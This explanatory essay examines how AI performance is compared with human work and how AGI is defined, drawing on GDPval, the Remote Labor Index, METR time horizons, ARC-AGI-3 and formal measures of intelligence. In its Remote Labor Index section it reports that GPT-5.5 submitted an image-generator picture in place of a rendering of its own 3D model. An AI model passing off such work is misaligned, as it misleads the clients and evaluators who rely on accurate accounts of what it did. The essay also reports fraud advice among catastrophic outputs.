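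Experts graded a subset of 220 tasks, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average. Each model got three attempts at each task, and three experts graded each attempt. The grading wasn't fully blind, because some models' work had recognisable features and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 80.3%.

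The AI won or tied 84.9% of the comparisons and lost only 15.1%, so even if ties don't count as wins, it won more often than it lost unless about 70% of the comparisons were ties. This is good evidence that AI had overtaken experienced professionals on this set of tasks. It doesn't show where AI ranks among professionals, because the AI's work on each task was compared with one person's work, not with that of a range of people at known percentiles.

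Weighting tasks by value could still change the size of the lead. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated each task's value by multiplying the hours it takes by the median wage in the occupation. The average task was worth $391 but the median only $147, because a few tasks were very large. The quartiles they report imply that the less valuable half of the tasks accounts for at most 14% of the total value, while the single most valuable task accounts for about 6%. A model could therefore win on half the tasks but capture only that small share of the value. This is a concern because the 2025 models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones.

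Graders also agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's, about 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5. Around 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% in the catastrophic category, which included wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. An ordinary win rate counts a catastrophic failure as one loss, the same as work that is slightly worse than the human's.

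GDPval's tasks come with full instructions, so it is a weak test of whether a system is "highly autonomous". In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context.

They also calculated how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough. If $M$ is the AI's working time, $R$ the time to review its work, $H$ the expert's time to do the task and $w$ the chance that the AI's work is good enough, the expected time is

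$$M + R + (1-w)H$$

GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts. But an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, and GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so having an expert review its work and redo what wasn't good enough was only 1.12 times faster than having the expert do everything. If 84.9% of the AI's work were good enough, and review took just as long, the process would be about 2.3 times faster. Even if all of it were good enough, reviewing it would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times. These figures matter for HLMI, which requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. They don't account for the damage from catastrophic mistakes.

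More recent GDPval figures often compare models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score, 1866, on a scale that sets one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, borrowed from chess ratings, a lead of $d$ points gives an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

which is about 82% for a lead of 266 points. That is how often Opus 5.5 should beat DeepSeek's model. It says nothing about how often either would beat an audio technician.

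### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses whole freelance projects, such as redesigning an engagement ring, animating an advertisement or drawing up plans for a bathroom. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the index contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. The main measure, the "automation rate", is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's and a client would accept it.

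When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Just over a year later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The sampling error on 41.3% is about six percentage points either way, so even the best model's true rate is probably still below half.

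Some of that rise comes from better harnesses. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, describes the changes. The models worked on a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, sending work back until it accepted the result or the project's budget ran out ($50 for most models, $150 for Fable 5). This is a reasonable way to test what AI can do in practice, but the rise reflects changes in models, software and spending together.

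The choice of judge makes a large difference too. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale Labs, built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about earlier models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, while human evaluators gave them 6.25% and 8.33%. In the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a rendering of its crude 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to notice this, and operating professional software is among the tasks current agents do worst. The automated judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it would be useful for tracking progress but not for deciding whether AI has overtaken professionals.

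### METR's time horizons

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, to find out how long each one takes. The model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises, and reads off the point at which the chance is 50%. In symbols, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $h$ is

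$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + (h/h_{50})^{k}}$$

where $h_{50}$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ describes how steeply success falls with length.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A 27-hour horizon means that the AI completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours. People often misread it as the time the AI spends working, or as a sign that the AI succeeds at every shorter task.

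Half is too low a success rate for many purposes. Setting $P = 0.8$ in the formula gives

$$h_{80} = h_{50} \times \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/k}$$

so the 80% horizon is always shorter, and much shorter when success falls only gradually with length. For Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, almost eleven times shorter. If the same ratio applied to a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about two and a half hours. The ratio varies between models, so this only illustrates the size of the effect. At the current pace, closing an elevenfold gap would take about a year.

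Time horizons also don't compare an AI's chance of success with a person's. They measure task length by how long people take, and people fail at long tasks too. METR's direct comparisons between AI and people are more relevant to a claim of superiority. In its November report, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

Time horizons also don't carry over to all kinds of work. On the RLI, the models' success rates didn't fall as the human time rose, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. The models couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game, but in minutes they finished some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. A 27-hour horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a 27-hour job in architecture.

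### Why the scores disagree

A single model's scores can vary widely between tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long professional workflows in 55 fields, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests work in business software. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of AutomationBench and scores the share of each task's objectives that an agent completes in simulated applications without breaking the rules it was given.

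Both scores are higher than those of earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, got 53.6% and 18.1%. But OpenAI gives no human score for either test, so the results don't show how Astra compares with people, however realistic the tasks are. If experienced professionals would get 50% on Agents' Last Exam, Astra has overtaken them, but if they would get 90%, it is well behind.

Comparing one model across all the tests makes it easier to see how the tests themselves affect the results. GPT-5.5 is an older model, but its results are available for four tests, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

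| Test | What the score measures | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Share of comparisons in which the AI's work beat or tied a professional's | 84.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Success at long professional workflows | 46.9% |
| AutomationBench | Success at tasks in business software | 12.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of freelance projects done at least as well as a paid professional | 6.3% |

GDPval and the RLI both compare AI with paid professionals, but GPT-5.5 scored more than thirteen times as high on GDPval as on the RLI, probably mainly because the tasks differ. Most GDPval tasks ask for a single file, and the instructions contain everything needed to produce it. Many RLI tasks involve 3D design, architecture, animation or audio, where an agent has to operate graphical programs and check how the result looks or sounds. Work that is better than a colleague's in most respects can also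 fail outright if a client couldn't use it.

The ranking of the models also changes from test to test. In OpenAI's July 2026 figures, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam by 46.9% to 40.5%, but on the RLI Fable 5 did more than twice as well as GPT-5.5. One would expect this if models' abilities are jagged across tasks, and it means that no single test can represent professional work in general.

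Reported scores on the same test can differ. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists GPT-5.6 Sol with a pass rate of 30.6% on Agents' Last Exam, well below OpenAI's 53.6%. TheNote's *GPT-5.5 beats Claude Fable 5 on brutal new Agents’ Last Exam benchmark* gives GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 24.0%, about half of OpenAI's figure. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. The pass rate is more useful to an employer who wants to hand over the work entirely, though one who can use a half-finished spreadsheet might prefer the higher figure.

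### Who chooses the tasks

OpenAI wrote the charter's definition, built GDPval and sells the models that GDPval ranks. Aguilera Briones compares this sort of position to a company writing its own safety standard, which may be good but isn't independent.

GDPval's researchers used published rules and government statistics to choose sectors and occupations, released the 220 graded tasks, and reported that a competitor's model had come first. This makes crude favouritism unlikely. A more serious problem is that the test excludes manual work, tasks that depend on communication between people or on proprietary software, and tasks that need a lot of unwritten knowledge. The 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, which is well under half of all American wages. Even a perfect score would therefore not show that AI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, unless the claim covered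 only digital work.

The best remedy is to have someone else choose the tasks. The RLI used projects that clients had paid for, and AI's lower scores on them suggest that the choice of tasks matters a great deal. This selection isn't neutral either, because freelance projects lean towards design and media. An insurance company, for example, has little use for animated advertisements. Buyers can avoid relying on either list by testing AI on a random sample of their own recent work.

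### Work that changes as machines take it over

Automation changes which work people do and what that work is worth. In the law office above, suppose AI takes over the letters and the contract analysis, and competition cuts the price of both by 90%. Together they are now worth $720 a month, while collecting evidence from clients is still worth $4,800. AI is no worse at anything, but the share of the work at which it is better, measured by value, has dropped from 60% to 13%. If people then find new paid work that AI can't do, the share drops further. By this measure, AI might never outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", because work loses much of its economic value soon after machines learn to do it well.

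Economists have the same difficulty with price indexes. Testers can use one of their solutions by choosing a year and keeping its tasks and weights. If the claim "AI outperforms humans at most of the work that people did in 2025, weighted by 2025 wages" is true, later changes in the economy can't make it false. The claim may become less interesting, since few people in 2040 will care about the work of 2025, and a tester could add a second figure based on current work. But the two figures measure different things, and people arguing about AGI shouldn't switch between them.

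The survival of paid jobs doesn't prove that humans are still better than AI at something. *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that some work would remain for people even if AI did every economically useful task more productively. One reason is comparative advantage. If computing power is scarce, a company might use it to design drugs and pay a person to book travel, even though AI would be better at both. People may also prefer that a human provide some services or make certain moral judgements. Employment figures are therefore poor evidence of whether AI does tasks better than people, though they are good evidence of how far it has replaced labour.

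### Jobs, tasks and the forecasts

A job also involves more than separate tasks. Somebody has to notice what needs doing, decide what comes first, remember what a client said last month and fix problems. Small failure rates add up too. If a project has 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, independently, it completes the project without an error only 36% of the time.

People make mistakes too, and both people and AI can catch some of them before they do harm. Testing larger units of work, as the RLI does with whole projects, would be better than arguing about the sum. Ideally, a test would give AI a role alongside real colleagues for several months. Until someone does this, high scores on separate tasks can support the claim that AI beats experts at those tasks, but they leave open whether it beats them at whole jobs.

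Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, points out in a chapter for the OECD that new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A company might therefore eliminate a job even if no AI could do it, so scores on human tasks may be of little use in predicting which workers AI will replace.

AI researchers' forecasts also depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Aguilera Briones notes that the median forecast also gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. For "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the median date was 2116, 69 years after the 2047 date for HLMI.

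Taken literally, the two answers are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply, they could presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist largely of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later date also includes the time needed to adopt AI, but the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The wording probably produced most of the gap. Respondents who got the question about full automation had first considered several particular occupations, which may have reminded them of the difficult parts of real jobs. Some may also have believed that a job is more than its tasks, in which case part of the gap reflects that belief rather than the wording.

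Surveys can also use the same term for different milestones. An earlier survey, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, defined HLMI as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That is much easier than being better than humans at every task, so the dates from the two surveys are not comparable.

Forecasts have still moved earlier when the wording stayed similar. A year before the 2023 survey, the median dates were 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for full automation. Such large changes in one year suggest that the researchers had little basis for an exact date. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues caution that the site's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so some of the difference between Metaculus's 2033 and the survey's 2047 comes from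 asking different questions.

A newer expert panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, published its first results in November 2025. Its median member expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That forecast is about AI's effect on society, which could be enormous even if people remained better at many tasks, so it can't be used to update the 2047 date.

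## Testing general problem-solving on unfamiliar problems

Ben takes "smarter than any human" to mean better at coping with new situations, so none of those scores would satisfy him. A model that drafts a better contract than a lawyer may have been trained on thousands of contracts. Ben wants to know how it would do on a problem that its training didn't cover and its developers didn't anticipate.

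### How preparation can buy a score

If a test's 1,000 questions are published, a program can get full marks by storing the answers, but it won't be able to answer a new question. The AI researcher François Chollet argues more generally in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system given unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise. Legg and Hutter give an example from chess in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

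Keeping the questions secret prevents a system from memorising the answers, but the system can still practise on near copies. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can invent puzzles like those in the test, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of rounds, few of the secret puzzles are really new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier sets of puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours, but its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

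Developers can also build the preparation into the harness. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the foundation then tested it on games the researchers hadn't seen. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% on another game. The model was the same throughout, so some of the credit for the 97.1% belongs to the people who designed the harness.

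### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's answer to the problem of preparation is to count performance everywhere. They imagine an agent that takes turns with an environment. On each turn the agent receives an observation and a reward, and responds with an action. The environment could be a chess game, a maze or a stock market. The agent's "universal intelligence" is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

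Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\mu$ is one environment. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts about a thousandth as much.

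Simple environments count more for two reasons. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter also want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers but gives 58, and an agent that expected 58 would do badly in a world where simple patterns usually continue.

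An environment can be complex in this sense and still be easy. It could be full of intricate relationships yet give the maximum reward whatever the agent did.

A made-up example with only three environments shows how specialists score on the measure. The generalist in the table learns simple patterns and plays chess poorly, while the chess program can only play chess.

| Environment | Bits needed | Weight | Generalist's reward | Chess program's reward |
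|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat whichever action paid last time | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Alternate between two actions | 5 | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 1 |

The generalist scores about 0.094 and the chess program about 0.001. Legg and Hutter likewise rank the real Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. They don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain handles information from human senses, so our scores might not be much higher than those of some learning algorithms.

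The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as possible, with simpler ones more probable by the same $2^{-K}$ rule. It updates these probabilities after each observation, then evaluates every available course of action and takes the step with the highest expected reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI has the best weighted average, but a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tasks. AIXI is sure to do better only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks.

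Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because it depends on the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. Finding that program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them never stop, and no general method can identify all of those in advance. AIXI depends on the same lengths, so no computer can run it either.

Testers could still approximate the measure, for example by generating random programs, using them as environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) attempt this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and acknowledge that building a practical test isn't straightforward. The C-Test, an older, related test, replaces $K$ with a computable quantity that also counts a program's running time. People have taken it, and its questions look like those in an IQ test.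 For example, the sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9. But the C-Test only requires people to spot patterns, whereas Legg and Hutter want agents to act and deal with the consequences.

### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, which is a bigger problem than the lack of an exact score. In the theory, the language is a "universal Turing machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. One such machine can simulate another using a translator program of fixed length, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a constant. That constant is often negligible, but $K$ is an exponent in the Legg-Hutter formula, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

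Suppose we switch the example above to a language with a built-in command for chess. Chess now takes 3 bits, and the other two environments take 10 and 12. The rewards stay the same, but the chess program now scores 0.125 and the generalist about 0.013, so their ranking is reversed.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that reversals can be arbitrarily extreme, even for AIXI. Suppose a version of AIXI based on one reference machine is placed in an environment where its first action leads to zero reward for ever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Some other reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Measured with that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, including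 one that does nothing, some reference machine brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard them as unnatural. Their existence doesn't show that ordinary reference machines would rank agents differently from one another. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that rankings could change, but they expected a switch between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and they may be right.

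The difficulty is specifying which machines are natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the calculation never reaches a stable answer. Accepting only machines with a short translator to some approved machine still leaves the problem of choosing the approved machine.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. A hospital, for instance, has no obvious reason to care more about the problems that the shortest programs can describe. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the measure to tasks "of current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. With a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its guarantees, and somebody would have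 to decide which tasks interest humans.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence by how little a system needs in order to become good at something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a stated scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. Priors are what the system had built in before it met the task, and experience is the practice it has had at the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already seen. Leaving out the weights in the full definition, the idea is roughly

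$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Two players might reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 10 hands and the other after 10,000. If each began with knowledge worth another 10 hands, the first player learned about 500 times as efficiently. But if the first player had already spent years on an almost identical game, most of that advantage would disappear, because that player started with more knowledge and the game wasn't really new to them.

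Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about whether a machine that looks up its answers is intelligent. Legg and Hutter don't mind how an agent works, so they would accept even an absurdly large table of stored answers if it succeeded across a wide enough range of environments. Leike and Hutter observe that an agent could come close to AIXI's score by memorising enough of AIXI's opening moves. The table would score poorly on Chollet's definition because its stored answers are all priors. Someone who only needs the answers could reasonably side with Legg and Hutter, but Chollet's definition suits Ben better because he expects to meet problems that aren't in the table.

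In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposed definition of intelligence, one speaker likes the definition very much, but another doubts that it captures everything people mean by the word. Someone who learns slowly but eventually proves a deep theorem, for example, seems intelligent in a way that speed of learning doesn't measure. Aguilera Briones has the more practical worry that a test built on the definition may measure skill at one type of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

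The ARC-AGI series tests problem-solving on unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search, and by 2024 the best competition entry had reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 has longer puzzles, which take people about five minutes each.

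ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games, so that players have to find things out by acting. Its designers let the games require only basic knowledge about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The games contain no words, numbers or learned conventions such as green meaning "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If it was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and work differently from the public ones, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

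### What happened on ARC-AGI-3

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses the developer's own memory system, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it gets too long. The scores below are for different settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

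| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Developer's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory affected Astra's results far more than effort did. Its worst result with the developer's harness was 34 percentage points above its best result with the standard harness.

The developer's harness seems fairer for comparing AI with people, because a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to reconstruct it from notes before every move. It also differs from Duke's harness because OpenAI designed its memory system for general use, and it worked on nearly all of the 55 private games in the test. ARC Prize reports both scores because they serve different purposes. The standard harness allows an equal comparison between companies, and the foundation believes a future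 AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra also played efficiently. On 96% of levels, it used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games. Astra's notes partly explain its efficiency. For each game, it invented a compact, algebra-like notation to record where things were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

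ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human efficiency on this measure and calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It doesn't conclude that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of what people learn to do, such as calming an angry customer, the games are small, each has a definite goal, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect.

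ARC Prize had said at the launch that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so this didn't change the standard after the fact. But the series aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, so each new version concentrates on something that AI still does badly. A system could pass one version after another and always face a new one. Testing whether a system is general, rather than finding where it is still weak, requires fixing the range of problems before looking at the results.

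The move count also leaves out most of what Chollet wanted to include. It starts at the first move, so it ignores everything Astra learned in training, and it doesn't count the reasoning between moves. People also bring prior knowledge, from decades of experience and from evolution. Restricting the games to basic knowledge reduces the advantage that either side gets from what it already knows. But a model may still have practised on similar games, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether Astra had. The result is strong evidence that AI can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind in fewer moves than people, but weaker evidence about how much training Astra needed to become able to do so.

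### No Free Lunch

Some researchers think testing for general intelligence is a mistake because no intelligence is general. They often cite the "No Free Lunch" theorems, which show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem.

For example, a forager finds four kinds of mushroom: red with spots, plain red, brown with spots and plain brown. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible ways to label them. The forager learns that both red kinds are poisonous and that the spotted brown kind is edible. Only two of the 16 labellings are still possible, and the forager has to guess whether the plain brown kind is edible.

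| How the learner guesses | If plain brown is edible | If plain brown is poisonous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the other brown kind | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Opposite of the other brown kind | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Toss a coin | Right half the time | Right half the time | 50% |

The same thing happens whatever the first three labels are. The 16 labellings form eight pairs that differ only in the fourth label, and any fixed method of guessing gets exactly one of each pair right. Its average is therefore

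$$\frac{8}{16} = 50\%$$

A brilliant naturalist does no better than a coin.

The result depends on giving all 16 labellings equal weight, which assumes that the mushrooms already examined provide no information about the next one. If mushrooms of the same colour are alike nine times out of ten, the first learner is right 90% of the time and the second only 10%. Legg and Hutter make the same reply to critics who use the No Free Lunch theorem against their measure, pointing out that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution over environments and their measure doesn't use one.

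The theorem shows that every successful learner relies on assumptions about which problems it will meet, but those assumptions don't have to be narrow. For example, the assumption that things that look alike often behave alike helps with mushrooms, engines and people.

### Are humans general?

Researchers have recently begun to dispute publicly whether human intelligence is general. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that human intelligence is specialised and only looks general to us.

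Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. Even the best people may be poor at other tasks. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest chess player of all time, but ordinary computers now play much better, and writing a program that can beat him isn't very hard. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echo.

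They add an argument about resources, which they connect with No Free Lunch. A system with a fixed amount of energy can devote it to a few tasks or spread it over many. If it spreads the energy over infinitely many tasks, each gets almost nothing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean the capacity to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains have this capacity and are "extremely general".

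Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain could learn everything that is computable, even under ideal conditions, and they consider this irrelevant because real people have limited time, memory and attention. Under those limits, people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and their intelligence seems general to them because they can't perceive their blind spots.

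The reply that real systems have limits is good. A pocket calculator with a few extra parts and unlimited memory could in principle compute anything too, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. For "general" to distinguish between actual systems, it has to refer to what they can do with the resources they have.

The claim about a tiny fraction is much weaker, because nearly all the problems counted are ones nobody would ever want to solve. Take every rule that gives a yes or no answer based on ten yes-or-no facts. There are 1,024 combinations of facts, so there are $2^{1024}$ rules. Fewer than $2^{1000}$ of them can have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, which is less than one in 16 million. The rest are practically lists of 1,024 unrelated answers. Failing to guess those answers isn't a blind spot, since no learner could do better. Real problems come from a world with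 regularities, where prices respond to shortages and yesterday's bus timetable is usually still valid today, rather than from a uniform draw over all possible rules.

The chess example also confuses level of skill with breadth. Carlsen's defeats show that people play chess at a low level compared with machines. That would be evidence against human generality only if people couldn't learn chess at all, but most children can learn it.

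Goldfeder and colleagues are still right that being as general as a human isn't the same as being general. People are bad at some important problems that have plenty of structure, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or finding patterns in data with thousands of variables. An AI could therefore be more general than people by handling more kinds of useful problems.

In place of AGI, they propose *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (SAI). An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks outside the human range. They measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this resembles Chollet's definition, but object to calling it general and don't think human performance should be the benchmark.

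Measuring the speed of learning is sensible, and it avoids having to test an endless list of tasks. But SAI leaves much the same things undefined as AGI does. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately don't define what makes a task useful. Speed also needs a unit, because an AI could solve an ARC-AGI-3 problem in fewer moves than a person but take more minutes.

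They also advise developers to build specialists, arguing that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. That may be good engineering when resources are tight. But they note that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks have something in common and harm it when they compete. The No Free Lunch theorem therefore can't settle whether one system can be excellent at both jobs, which has to be tested by experiment.

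### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

If every learner depends on assumptions about the problems it will meet, a claim of generality should specify those problems. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this into a formal definition. Instead of "system $A$ is an AGI", Majumdar writes a statement with four further terms, which in slightly different notation is

$$\text{AGI}(A \mid T, D, P, B)$$

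$T$ is a family of tasks, and $D$ is a distribution that gives the probability of each task. $P$ is the performance measure, and $B$ is a budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools. The system must meet nine conditions. The basic one is breadth, which means that the system reaches a set standard with at least a set probability on a task drawn from $D$. Others include learning a new task with limited practice and benefiting from earlier tasks.

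Majumdar proves that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses a task the system does well and one it does badly, with the passing standard set between its two scores. The system passes under a distribution that always produces the first task and fails under one that always produces the second. Majumdar also proves that a system's lowest average score under any distribution is its score on its worst task. A system that is competent under every distribution must therefore be competent at every task, which no human is.

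According to Majumdar's abstract, another theorem shows that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy a system's claim to be an AGI, but the theorem itself is weaker. It requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks. A system that never fails under the current distribution keeps its status until tasks it can't do make up more than 5% of the total. A system that already fails on 4% loses its status once such tasks replace slightly more than 1% of the mix. A system's status is therefore fragile only if it barely passes.

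Majumdar concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify a distribution of tasks. This goes too far as a description of how people talk, because people who forecast AGI by 2030 usually have human work and everyday problems in mind. The details they leave out matter only if they could change the answer. They currently could, because AI is well ahead of people on some unfamiliar problems and behind on others.

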